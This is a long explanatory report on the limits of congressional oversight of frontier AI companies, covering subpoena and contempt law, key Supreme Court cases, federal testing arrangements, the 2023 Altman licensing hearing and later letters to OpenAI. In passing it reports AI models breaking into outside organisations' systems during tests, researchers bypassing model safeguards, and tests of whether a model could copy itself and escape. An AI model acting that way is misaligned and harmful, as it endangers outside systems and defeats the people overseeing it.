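# Congressional oversight of frontier AI companies and its limits

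## What a congressional committee can and cannot make an AI company do

Congressional oversight is how committees of the US Congress find out how existing laws operate and whether the country needs new ones. Most of it concerns government agencies, but committees may also question private companies. Since 2023 they have questioned frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A committee can ask such a company how it tested a model, demand the test results and make its chief executive answer under oath, but it cannot order the company to delay, change or withdraw the model.

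A congressional committee can compel an AI company to provide information, because each chamber of Congress holds that power on its own and has delegated it to its committees. A committee cannot forbid the company's conduct. That takes a law, which needs both chambers and normally the President's signature, or an agency acting under such a law. The company therefore decides whether to deploy a model to its own staff, selected customers or the public, unless a statute governs that decision. Statutes do govern the equivalent decisions in aviation and nuclear power, where regulators hold licensing power, meaning they can forbid an activity or product until they have approved it. No federal agency held a general power of that kind over AI models in December 2026.

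### From a letter to a subpoena

Committees get most of their information by asking for it. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes informal and voluntary methods as the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations.

The mildest method is a letter. Any member of either chamber can send one, and the company can answer in full, answer in part or ignore it without penalty. A letter from a committee's chair, the majority-party member who runs it, carries more weight than one from an ordinary member because the chair can usually follow it with stronger measures. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), warned corporate clients that ignoring an informal request is rarely wise, since the reply shapes the record for any later inquiry. Briefings are also voluntary.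 Company staff meet committee staff, usually in private, and the company chooses whom to send and what to show.

A hearing lets committee members question a company in public, and the chair decides whether to hold one and on what subject. An invited executive may decline, and the chair must then either drop the matter or compel attendance. House rules guarantee each committee member up to five minutes with each witness, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) notes. That is enough time for a pointed question but probably not for a technical one, such as how a company measured a model's hacking ability.

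Investigators who want detail tend to prefer a transcribed interview, in which committee members or staff question a witness, usually in private and usually with the witness's consent. They can interview the engineer who ran a test as well as the executive who approved the release. A witness who refuses may face a deposition, which a committee can compel and which is taken under oath. In the Congress of 2025 and 2026, the House let every standing committee except Rules take depositions. Fewer Senate committees have that authority. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) describes the House procedure, in which lawyers for the majority and minority parties get equal time, in rounds of up to 60 minutes a side. The chair rules on objections from the witness's lawyer, and only a committee member can appeal the ruling.

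A subpoena is a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. No judge approves it in advance. In the House, nearly every committee chair can issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the leading member from the minority party. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can issue one without the ranking member's consent, though many committees in both chambers also allow a majority vote to authorise a subpoena, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*.

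A company that receives a congressional subpoena generally cannot ask a court to cancel it. The company has to refuse to comply, wait for Congress to act against it, and raise its objections then. Courts have been more open to a suit when a committee demands someone's records from a third party. If a committee sought a developer's files from its cloud provider or from an independent evaluator that tests its models, such as METR, the developer could try to block the handover by suing the provider or evaluator.

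Members of the minority party can use only the voluntary methods. Each chamber's rules give its compulsory power to committees, which act through their chair or a majority vote, and the majority party controls both. Minority members therefore cannot open an official investigation or issue a subpoena. They can write letters, seek voluntary cooperation and question the witnesses who appear, and they have a limited right to call witnesses at a hearing the chair has scheduled. In most Senate committees, the ranking member can also obstruct an inquiry by withholding consent to the chair's subpoena.

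In the summer of 2026, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into outside organisations' systems during internal tests, Representative Greg Casar and other House Democrats wrote to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking for a hearing with the companies' leaders, as Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath* reported. As members of the minority, they could only ask. Democrats won both chambers that November and will chair the committees from 3 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects subpoenas early in the year, once the committees have organised and adopted their rules.

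### Enforcing a subpoena against a company

Defying a congressional subpoena is contempt of Congress. A committee cannot punish it alone and must persuade its chamber to act, which the chamber can do in up to three ways.

| Route | Who starts it | Who decides | What the recipient faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chamber's own ("inherent") contempt power | The full House or Senate, by resolution | The same chamber, after a hearing | Detention until the witness complies, and no longer than that Congress lasts |
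| Criminal referral under 2 U.S.C. 192 and 194 | The committee reports the refusal and, in practice, the chamber votes to refer it | The Justice Department, then a grand jury and a court | One to twelve months in jail and a fine |
| Civil action under 28 U.S.C. 1365 | The Senate, by resolution | The federal district court in Washington, D.C. | A court order to comply, then contempt of court |

The inherent contempt power is the oldest and needs no other branch of government. The chamber's Sergeant at Arms arrests the witness and brings them before the members, who hear the defence and vote. Neither chamber appears to have used this power since the 1930s, and critics have called it cumbersome and "unseemly". It is still lawful, and in the 1970s Senator Sam Ervin got some cooperation from the Nixon administration by threatening to use it, but an AI company would have reason to doubt such a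 threat.

The familiar way to enforce a committee subpoena is criminal referral. Under section 192, anyone who wilfully defies a valid subpoena commits a misdemeanour. Under section 194, the chamber's presiding officer certifies the facts to the US attorney, "whose duty it shall be" to take them to a grand jury. Despite that wording, the Justice Department has repeatedly claimed discretion over whether to proceed. It has used that discretion mostly to protect executive officials who withheld information on a President's instructions, a protection that private companies don't have. The discretion still matters for AI companies, because if the House refers an AI executive for prosecution in 2027, the referral will go to the Trump administration's Justice Department. Even a conviction may not produce the documents, because the statute punishes the refusal but doesn't compel compliance.

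A civil suit is less immediately threatening but more effective at obtaining documents. If the court finds the subpoena valid and no privilege applies, it orders the recipient to comply, and continued refusal is contempt of court. Section 1365 excludes executive officials who assert a governmental privilege, but it covers private companies. The Senate brought such a suit in 2016 against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising website.

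Congress has given the Senate a statutory right to sue to enforce subpoenas, but not the House. House committees have still sued successfully, with authorisation from the full House or from a leadership body, the Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group. In the case over testimony from Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, the full federal appeals court in Washington held that the House had standing to sue. A three-judge panel then ruled against the House on another ground, partly because it had no statutory right to sue like the Senate's. The court vacated the panel's ruling after the parties settled for a private transcribed interview, so the question remains open, and a company could raise it. The case lasted from August 2019 to May 2021. House subpoenas expire with each two-year Congress, so a well-funded company can hope to litigate until one expires.

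A House chair can therefore issue a subpoena more easily, but a Senate committee is in a stronger position to enforce one. Both usually prefer to negotiate. Morrison Foerster expects the new Congress to issue many subpoenas but litigate selectively, because enforcement is hard and disputes usually end in negotiated compliance.

Lying to a committee can be a crime whether or not the witness is under oath. A witness under oath who wilfully makes a false statement on a material matter commits perjury (18 U.S.C. 1621), provided the committee has a quorum present, normally two members in the House and one in the Senate. Most statements to committees are unsworn, but under 18 U.S.C. 1001 a knowingly false statement in a committee's investigation can still bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The Congressional Research Service reads this law as covering staff interviews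 as well as hearings. Corruptly obstructing an inquiry, for instance by destroying or altering documents, is also a crime (18 U.S.C. 1505). The Justice Department again decides whether to prosecute. These laws do not require a company to answer voluntary questions, nor do they stop it from later changing a release plan that it described honestly.

### What the Supreme Court has said about the power to investigate

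The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. The Supreme Court inferred the power to investigate from the power to legislate, most fully in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee was examining why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome oil-lease scandal. It subpoenaed Daugherty's brother Mally, a private citizen, who refused to appear, and the Senate ordered his arrest. A lower court ruled for Mally, reasoning that the committee was in effect putting the Attorney General on trial.

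The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It reasoned that a legislature cannot legislate wisely without information, which it often lacks. Experience had shown that requests for information often fail and that volunteered information is not always accurate or complete, so the power to make laws must include some means of compelling people to provide it. The committee needed only a subject "on which legislation could be had", and the Court presumed that legislation was the committee's real object. An inquiry into AI releases easily meets that test, since Congress could pass a law on how companies test and release models.

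*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limits Congress's power to compel answers from witnesses. John Watkins, a labour organiser, answered questions from the House Un-American Activities Committee about himself but would not name people who he believed had left the Communist Party. The Supreme Court called the investigative power broad and said it extended to "proposed or possibly needed statutes", but it overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had not made its subject clear enough for him to judge whether the questions were pertinent. Due process requires that clarity before a witness risks prison for refusing to answer. The Court also said that Congress has no general power to expose private affairs or to punish the people it investigates. A committee questioning an AI company can address the pertinence problem by defining its subject at the start, for example in the chair's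 opening statement.

Judges rarely stop a congressional inquiry before it ends, and the Supreme Court explained why in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975). A Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed a bank for an antiwar group's records, and the group sued. The Court held that issuing the subpoena was a legislative act, so the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protected the members of Congress from the suit. It compared investigation to research, which goes up blind alleys, and concluded that "there need be no predictable end result". A frontier developer therefore cannot defeat a subpoena by arguing that the committee has no bill in mind.

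The most recent of the four cases, *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), concerned House committee subpoenas to President Trump's accounting firm and banks for his personal financial records. The Court told the lower courts to examine the subpoenas more closely, considering whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoenas were broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose was, and how heavily they burdened the President. An ordinary company cannot invoke these considerations, because they arise from rivalry between two branches of government. The Congressional Research Service finds nothing in the opinion to suggest that the majority meant to change the rules for inquiries that do not involve the President. *Mazars* also repeated an older rule, which applies to everyone, that Congress may not use a subpoena for law enforcement or to try someone for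 wrongdoing.

A company has a few other arguments. The committee must act within its jurisdiction (the subjects its chamber's rules assign to it) and follow its own procedures, and the Supreme Court has reversed contempt convictions when committees failed to do so. Individual employees can invoke the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. The Court has never relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech to invalidate a congressional subpoena. Objecting to the breadth of a demand is also a weak defence. In 1960 the Court upheld a demand for "all records, correspondence and memoranda" of an organisation on the subject under inquiry. Confidentiality is an even weaker defence, because committees do not consider themselves bound even by attorney-client privilege, though in practice they often compromise over it.

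### Why no committee could hold a veto over releases

Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot constitutionally pass a statute that forbids the release of a frontier model until a committee, such as the Senate Commerce Committee, approves it.

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration authorities, acting for the Attorney General, suspended his deportation. The House canceled the suspension by a simple resolution, under a statute that let either chamber of Congress do so. The Supreme Court struck that provision down because the House's vote changed the legal rights and duties of people outside the legislative branch. An act with that effect is legislation, and the Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same text of any legislation and then present it to the President. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that Congress had written such vetoes into nearly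 200 statutes as a check on the powers it was giving agencies.

A committee's refusal to approve a model would likewise turn a lawful release into an unlawful one, even though a committee is only part of one chamber. An earlier statute granting the veto would not help, because the provision struck down in *Chadha* also came from a properly enacted statute. Congress can ban a class of releases itself or give an agency the power to license them. It can then overturn the agency's rules under the Congressional Review Act, which speeds up the procedure but still requires passage by both chambers and presentation to the President. Congress could probably also require developers to notify a committee and wait a fixed number of days before release, since the statute, rather than the committee, would impose the delay.

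These cases support a modest view of oversight's purpose. If committees may investigate only to help Congress legislate, an inquiry succeeds when members learn enough to decide whether a law is needed, even if they reasonably decide it is not and the company's release schedule stays the same. A committee that used its subpoenas mainly to force a company to change its conduct would also give the company an argument against them in court.

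The Congressional Research Service lists drawing public attention to an issue among the purposes of oversight, and Woodrow Wilson, then a young scholar, argued in 1885 that informing the public mattered even more than making laws. Companies do respond to publicity. But the Service also counts follow-through on a committee's recommendations among the marks of effective oversight. Publicity is a persuasive defence of any single inquiry, but it becomes less persuasive as inquiries accumulate and Congress neither legislates nor explains why it has chosen not to.

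Committees also have less leverage over AI companies than over the federal agencies they usually oversee. When an agency resists, Congress can cut its budget, narrow its authority or, in the Senate, hold up its nominees. A committee's main threat against a frontier developer is legislation, which is credible only to the extent that there are votes to pass it.

### Federal authority over releases in December 2026

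The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the federal office that tests frontier models, and it does so by agreement with the companies. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) described as building on earlier voluntary ones. Partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic dating from 2024 continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI's staff can examine models before and after public release, and by May they had completed more than 40 evaluations, as ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reported. CAISI has no licensing power, so it cannot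 block a release if a test goes badly. It also has no inspection power, the legal right to enter, observe and examine records without a company's consent. Committees can question CAISI about its work as well as questioning the companies, though some of its testing takes place in classified settings.

President Trump added a second voluntary channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners". Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Even this voluntary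 channel was contentious; the White House had invited AI company leaders to a signing ceremony in May, and Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, attribute its collapse to a few last-minute calls.

The disclaimer conceded less than it seems to. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the President could not lawfully have imposed a licensing scheme without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration settled the details of its voluntary cybersecurity tests in early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September.

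The federal government did once use its legal powers to interrupt a release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department reportedly acted on a claim that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could reach their full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it shut off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

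No committee could have sent that letter, and it is doubtful that Commerce could lawfully send it. Letters telling a single company that it needs a licence are routine in the chip trade, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce relied on a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither fits a worldwide ban on foreign users very well.

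The harder question is whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Someone who sends a prompt receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the underlying technology. The Commerce Department's best reply is probably that a rival can train its own model on enough of these answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three earlier Commerce opinions that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and a pending bill that would give the department authority to control remote use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

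*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that no federal agency "has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong". The June letter did rest on an authority, but one that was far from clear. Bills before Congress would create a regulator with explicit powers, but none had become law by early December 2026.

Meanwhile, the executive branch gets a lot from AI companies just by asking. On the day of Commerce's partial exemption, another developer announced that it was limiting a new model's launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. It had dropped that request by October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing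 of AI models* (2026).

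## The 2023 Senate hearing on licensing AI, and what followed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to create an agency that could license advanced AI models, and senators from both parties welcomed the idea. Congress never created the agency. Three years later Altman returned to Washington and asked lawmakers not to require government approval before a company releases a model.

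### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that thirteen senators attended, four of them from outside the subcommittee. Blumenthal called the hearing the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI".

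Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI. Blumenthal began by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and software had read in a clone of his voice. He then said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Several colleagues from both parties expressed the same regret about social media.

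Altman raised licensing in his opening statement, but his fullest account of it came in reply to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, contains the exchange. Altman wanted a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards built around dangerous capabilities, with specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Finally, he wanted experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit whether a model met the standards.

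Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models the law would cover. Altman said the easiest way to decide was by the amount of computing power used in training, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to decide by what a model could do and, when pressed, gave the examples of a model that could manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and one that could help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing for the much more powerful systems he expected to follow, and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

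In the softer written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) proposed "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold, together with incentives to comply. A law requiring only registration would have satisfied this proposal, but the government would have learned only that a model existed, and the company would have kept control of every deployment decision.

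Marcus's proposals at the hearing went about as far as Altman's. He called for a safety review before any wide release, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and an agency that could recall a product afterwards. IBM's Montgomery disagreed. Her company wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections or hiring, through existing agencies. When Lindsey Graham, the South Carolina Republican, asked whether a new agency should regulate the technology, she said she didn't think so, but acknowledged that some AI tools might need a licence.

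Graham was the keenest Republican supporter of licensing. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant until a commission licenses it, and he wanted an equivalent for AI that would be "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and absolutely needed an agency that could. Cory Booker of New Jersey pressed Montgomery to accept the case for a specialised regulator, and Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, said he hoped Congress would create a great one. Durbin couldn't recall large companies ever having come to "plead with us to regulate them".

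The subcommittee's leaders were more doubtful. Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade. Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around 'em" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. Hirono agreed that very powerful systems would need something like licensing but said she could not yet picture a workable scheme. Kennedy told Marcus he was not sure he agreed with an FDA-style review.

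The senators drew out a more definite proposal than Altman had brought. But there was more support for the general idea of licensing than for any particular law. The senators had not settled who would need a licence, what tests a company would have to pass or how the agency would hire people able to judge the results. Fortune (2023) published a report that day saying there was no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules.

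No one at the hearing asked Altman to delay or withdraw a product. Hawley asked about a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman answered that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, was not yet training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. This was useful information about the company's schedule, but it described decisions OpenAI had already made. Booker and Blumenthal opposed or dismissed the idea of a pause.

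Altman had told senators in May that a model should have to pass specific tests, and Kennedy followed up in writing to ask which tests a model must pass before OpenAI deploys it. Altman replied on 22 June in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023). OpenAI did not yet have a fixed list. It sent especially novel or capable models to an internal safety board, and it sometimes set numerical targets, such as the share of harmful requests a model must refuse. At other times it judged more broadly whether its understanding of the risks had settled and its safeguards were sufficient. Altman again supported licensing future models, and compared this with the licensing of air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He also conceded that nobody had yet worked out how to define the models a licence would cover.

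### From a licensing framework to a spending roadmap

The subcommittee held a second AI hearing on 25 July, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the witnesses. It was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), and came a week after the Biden administration secured voluntary safety commitments from leading developers. On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for a bill, which Blumenthal called the first tough and comprehensive blueprint for AI legislation.

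Senator Blumenthal's office published the framework, which was a compromise between the two senators' positions at the May hearing. Companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting serious incidents. The body could audit applicants. The framework would also let people harmed by AI sue, as Hawley had wanted, and companies could not claim the protection of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

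Altman and the framework both proposed licensing, but their schemes would have worked differently. The framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a model it would cover, whereas Altman had said that current models did not need licensing. Altman wanted each powerful model to pass set tests before release. The framework made the licence depend on whether the company ran a sound safety programme, and it did not say whether the oversight body could block the release of a particular model that tested badly. A bill would have had to settle that point. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023. It did not appear that year. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a copy of the framework collected in September 2024 for a database of AI laws and proposals, was still listed as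 a proposal that had not been enacted.

By then the Senate's leadership had started a separate process. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, organised nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The first was on 13 September, one day after the Blumenthal-Hawley subcommittee had questioned executives from Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia in public (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology leaders attended, along with labour and civil rights representatives.

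The forums were closed to the press and public. Participants did not testify under oath, and the organisers posted written statements but no transcript. Schumer said afterwards that everyone at the first forum had raised a hand when asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Hawley refused to attend and objected to letting the largest technology companies advise senators in private. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that senators could not question the guests directly. The format probably helped educate senators who would never have sat through a technical hearing. But agreeing that government should play "a role" committed companies to very little, and no one could later hold an executive to an answer the public had not heard.

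Schumer's group published its conclusions, the Senate's AI roadmap, on 15 May 2024, almost exactly a year after Altman's testimony. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research and development, but did not propose a licensing agency. It encouraged committees to work out in what circumstances the law should require frontier models to be evaluated before deployment, roughly the question Ossoff had put to Altman. The roadmap left the committees of jurisdiction to draft any bills.

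In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill that would have given a statutory basis to the AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, but the full Senate never passed it. A bill to create an office that would review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks was introduced in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. Members introduced more than 150 AI bills during that Congress, though the total depends on how much a bill must say about AI to count. A few AI provisions became law, mostly inside the annual defence acts, but none created a licensing body.

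### The 2024 letters to OpenAI

While the legislation stalled, individual members took up two narrower matters with OpenAI. The first was the agreements departing employees had been signing never to criticise the company, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. These agreements became public in May 2024. The second was OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The leaders of the team doing that research left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power.

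OpenAI dealt with most of the first problem before any member of Congress wrote to the company. Altman apologised on 18 May for the threat to employees' equity and said the company had never carried it out. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. Press coverage and pressure from former employees led to these changes.

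Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and four colleagues wrote to Altman on 22 July. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge of computing power for safety work, confirm that it would not enforce its old non-disparagement agreements, and give the government its next major model to test before release. They requested answers by 13 August. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July in a letter that the company made public. He confirmed that OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement terms in May, and said that the computing pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than a single team.

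That answer usefully put OpenAI on record, but it also made the pledge harder to check. An outsider could ask whether one named team had received its share, whereas "safety work across the company" could include much that OpenAI would have done anyway. OpenAI did not include an accounting of how much computing power it had used, and the senators did not obtain one afterwards, as far as the public record shows.

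The senators' request for government testing came closer to affecting a deployment decision. Around the time of Kwon's reply, Altman said that OpenAI was working with the AI Safety Institute on early access to its next major model. The institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August. The agreements came after the senators' letter, but negotiations were under way before OpenAI answered it, and the institute had its own reasons to want an agreement. The senators may have sped up OpenAI's agreement, but it did not let the institute block a release.

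Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record of protecting whistleblowers, wrote to OpenAI on 1 August after whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements could discourage staff from reporting wrongdoing to regulators. He asked for the current agreements and for evidence that OpenAI had fixed them. Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed on 8 August with questions about protections for staff who raised safety concerns and about Altman's possible conflicts of interest. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to either letter comparable to the one it sent Schatz. In October it published its policy on how employees can raise concerns, including their right to go to regulators. The letters and the complaint to the Commission may well have contributed to that.

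None of the three letters was a formal committee demand, and none threatened a subpoena. They produced a public confirmation of reforms OpenAI had already made, a reinterpretation of the computing pledge, and perhaps somewhat faster action on testing and whistleblowing. There is no public evidence that they changed the date or terms of a model's release. Grassley did use what he had learned to legislate, as the Supreme Court's cases on congressional investigations envisage. In May 2025 he introduced a bipartisan bill to protect AI employees who report dangers or violations of law.

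### How Altman's position changed

*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. In August 2024 the company opposed California's S.B. 1047, which would have imposed safety duties and possible liability on frontier developers but did not require a licence. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should set the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was compatible with Altman's testimony, but by then Congress had shown little sign of writing any.

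Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its Republican chair, Ted Cruz, had called the hearing to discuss how the United States could win the AI race, and the other witnesses came from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Altman now said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He said developers needed to move quickly and that it was hard to see how they could comply with 50 different sets of state rules. He supported a single federal framework, provided it was light.

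In June 2026, days after President Trump's order set up voluntary testing, Sam Altman urged lawmakers to reject proposals for federal approval before a public launch, according to people familiar with his message cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). He asked them instead to fund more testing at the Commerce Department and to hire government scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

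Altman wanted capable government testers in both 2023 and 2026, but his later proposal dropped the consequence of failing a test. His 2023 proposal would have let an agency refuse or revoke a licence, while under the later one government scientists would report what they found and OpenAI would decide whether to release the model.

When Senator Welch asked in 2023 about the dangers of an AI agency, Altman said it might slow American companies while China moved faster, and might burden small companies with rules only large ones could afford to follow. At the time, he treated both as problems to solve in designing the agency. By 2025, he was citing the concern about China as a reason not to require approval before AI models are released.

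According to CSIS, the federal government had also turned sharply against AI regulation after Trump took office in 2025, so a company that kept asking for licences would have had few allies in the White House. OpenAI also had more to lose from a delayed release as its rivals improved. An honest change of mind is hard to separate from commercial interest here, and both may have led Altman to the same position. But he could not say that AI had turned out less powerful than he expected, because he had proposed the licence for systems stronger than GPT-4, and those had arrived. In April 2026 Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS says the White House then briefly explored a government review of such models before deployment. Altman therefore argued against approvals when they had again become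 a real possibility.

### Whether Congress missed its chance

Altman later changed his position, which he had never promised to keep, and the senators who had agreed with him were equally free to change theirs. Welch already had a bill to create a digital regulator, but the friendly hearing did not give him the votes to pass it. He probably needed 60 to overcome a filibuster.

For roughly 18 months, conditions for passing a law were about as good as they have been. The best-known AI company was asking for regulation, senators of both parties had endorsed some version of it, and the Biden administration was sympathetic. Congress spent much of that time on the forums and the roadmap, and then the November 2024 elections brought in an administration that opposed most AI regulation. The series of hearings that Blumenthal opened in May 2023 failed in its stated aim of writing the rules.

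Congress was arguably right to hold back. It could not have written a good licensing law in 2023 because no one knew what standard a model should have to meet. OpenAI's written answers to Kennedy are strong evidence for this. An agency told to approve models without reliable tests would have either approved nearly everything or blocked products for reasons it could not defend. The established companies might have gained most, since they could afford the paperwork. Marcus, who wanted an agency, warned the senators that a badly designed one could keep out small competitors while achieving little. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force recommended proceeding step by step and relying on each industry's regulators. States were free to go further but mostly did not. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that followed existing industry practice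 became law.

This argument is persuasive against requiring a licence for every frontier model in 2023, but weaker as a defence of passing nothing. An agency takes years to staff. If Congress had created one in 2024 with powers only to collect test results and incident reports, it could have been developing better tests by the time Mythos appeared. The Commerce Department might then have had a better option in June 2026 than an export-control letter of doubtful legality.

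A narrower law would also have had the widest support at the hearing. Blumenthal proposed starting with transparency, accountability and limits on certain uses, and all three witnesses agreed, including Montgomery, who opposed a new agency. In 2025, California and New York both enacted laws requiring frontier developers to publish their safety practices. In fairness to Congress, the states had two more years of industry practice to copy. But Congress could have required disclosure without deciding whether Altman was right about licences, and it had not done so by December 2026.

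## The 2025 Senate inquiry into chatbots and children

In the autumn of 2025, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to invented characters, changed how their chatbots treated teenagers while a Senate subcommittee was investigating them. No federal law required the changes. The episode is therefore the best evidence that congressional publicity can change what companies deploy, but that evidence is weaker than the timing suggests. Meta had started rewriting its rules before the subcommittee acted, and OpenAI had promised its main safeguard two weeks before the hearing. All three companies were also under pressure from families or officials who could take them to court.

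### From Meta's internal rules to the hearing

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set rules for the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters story carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called those passages erroneous, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them earlier that month.

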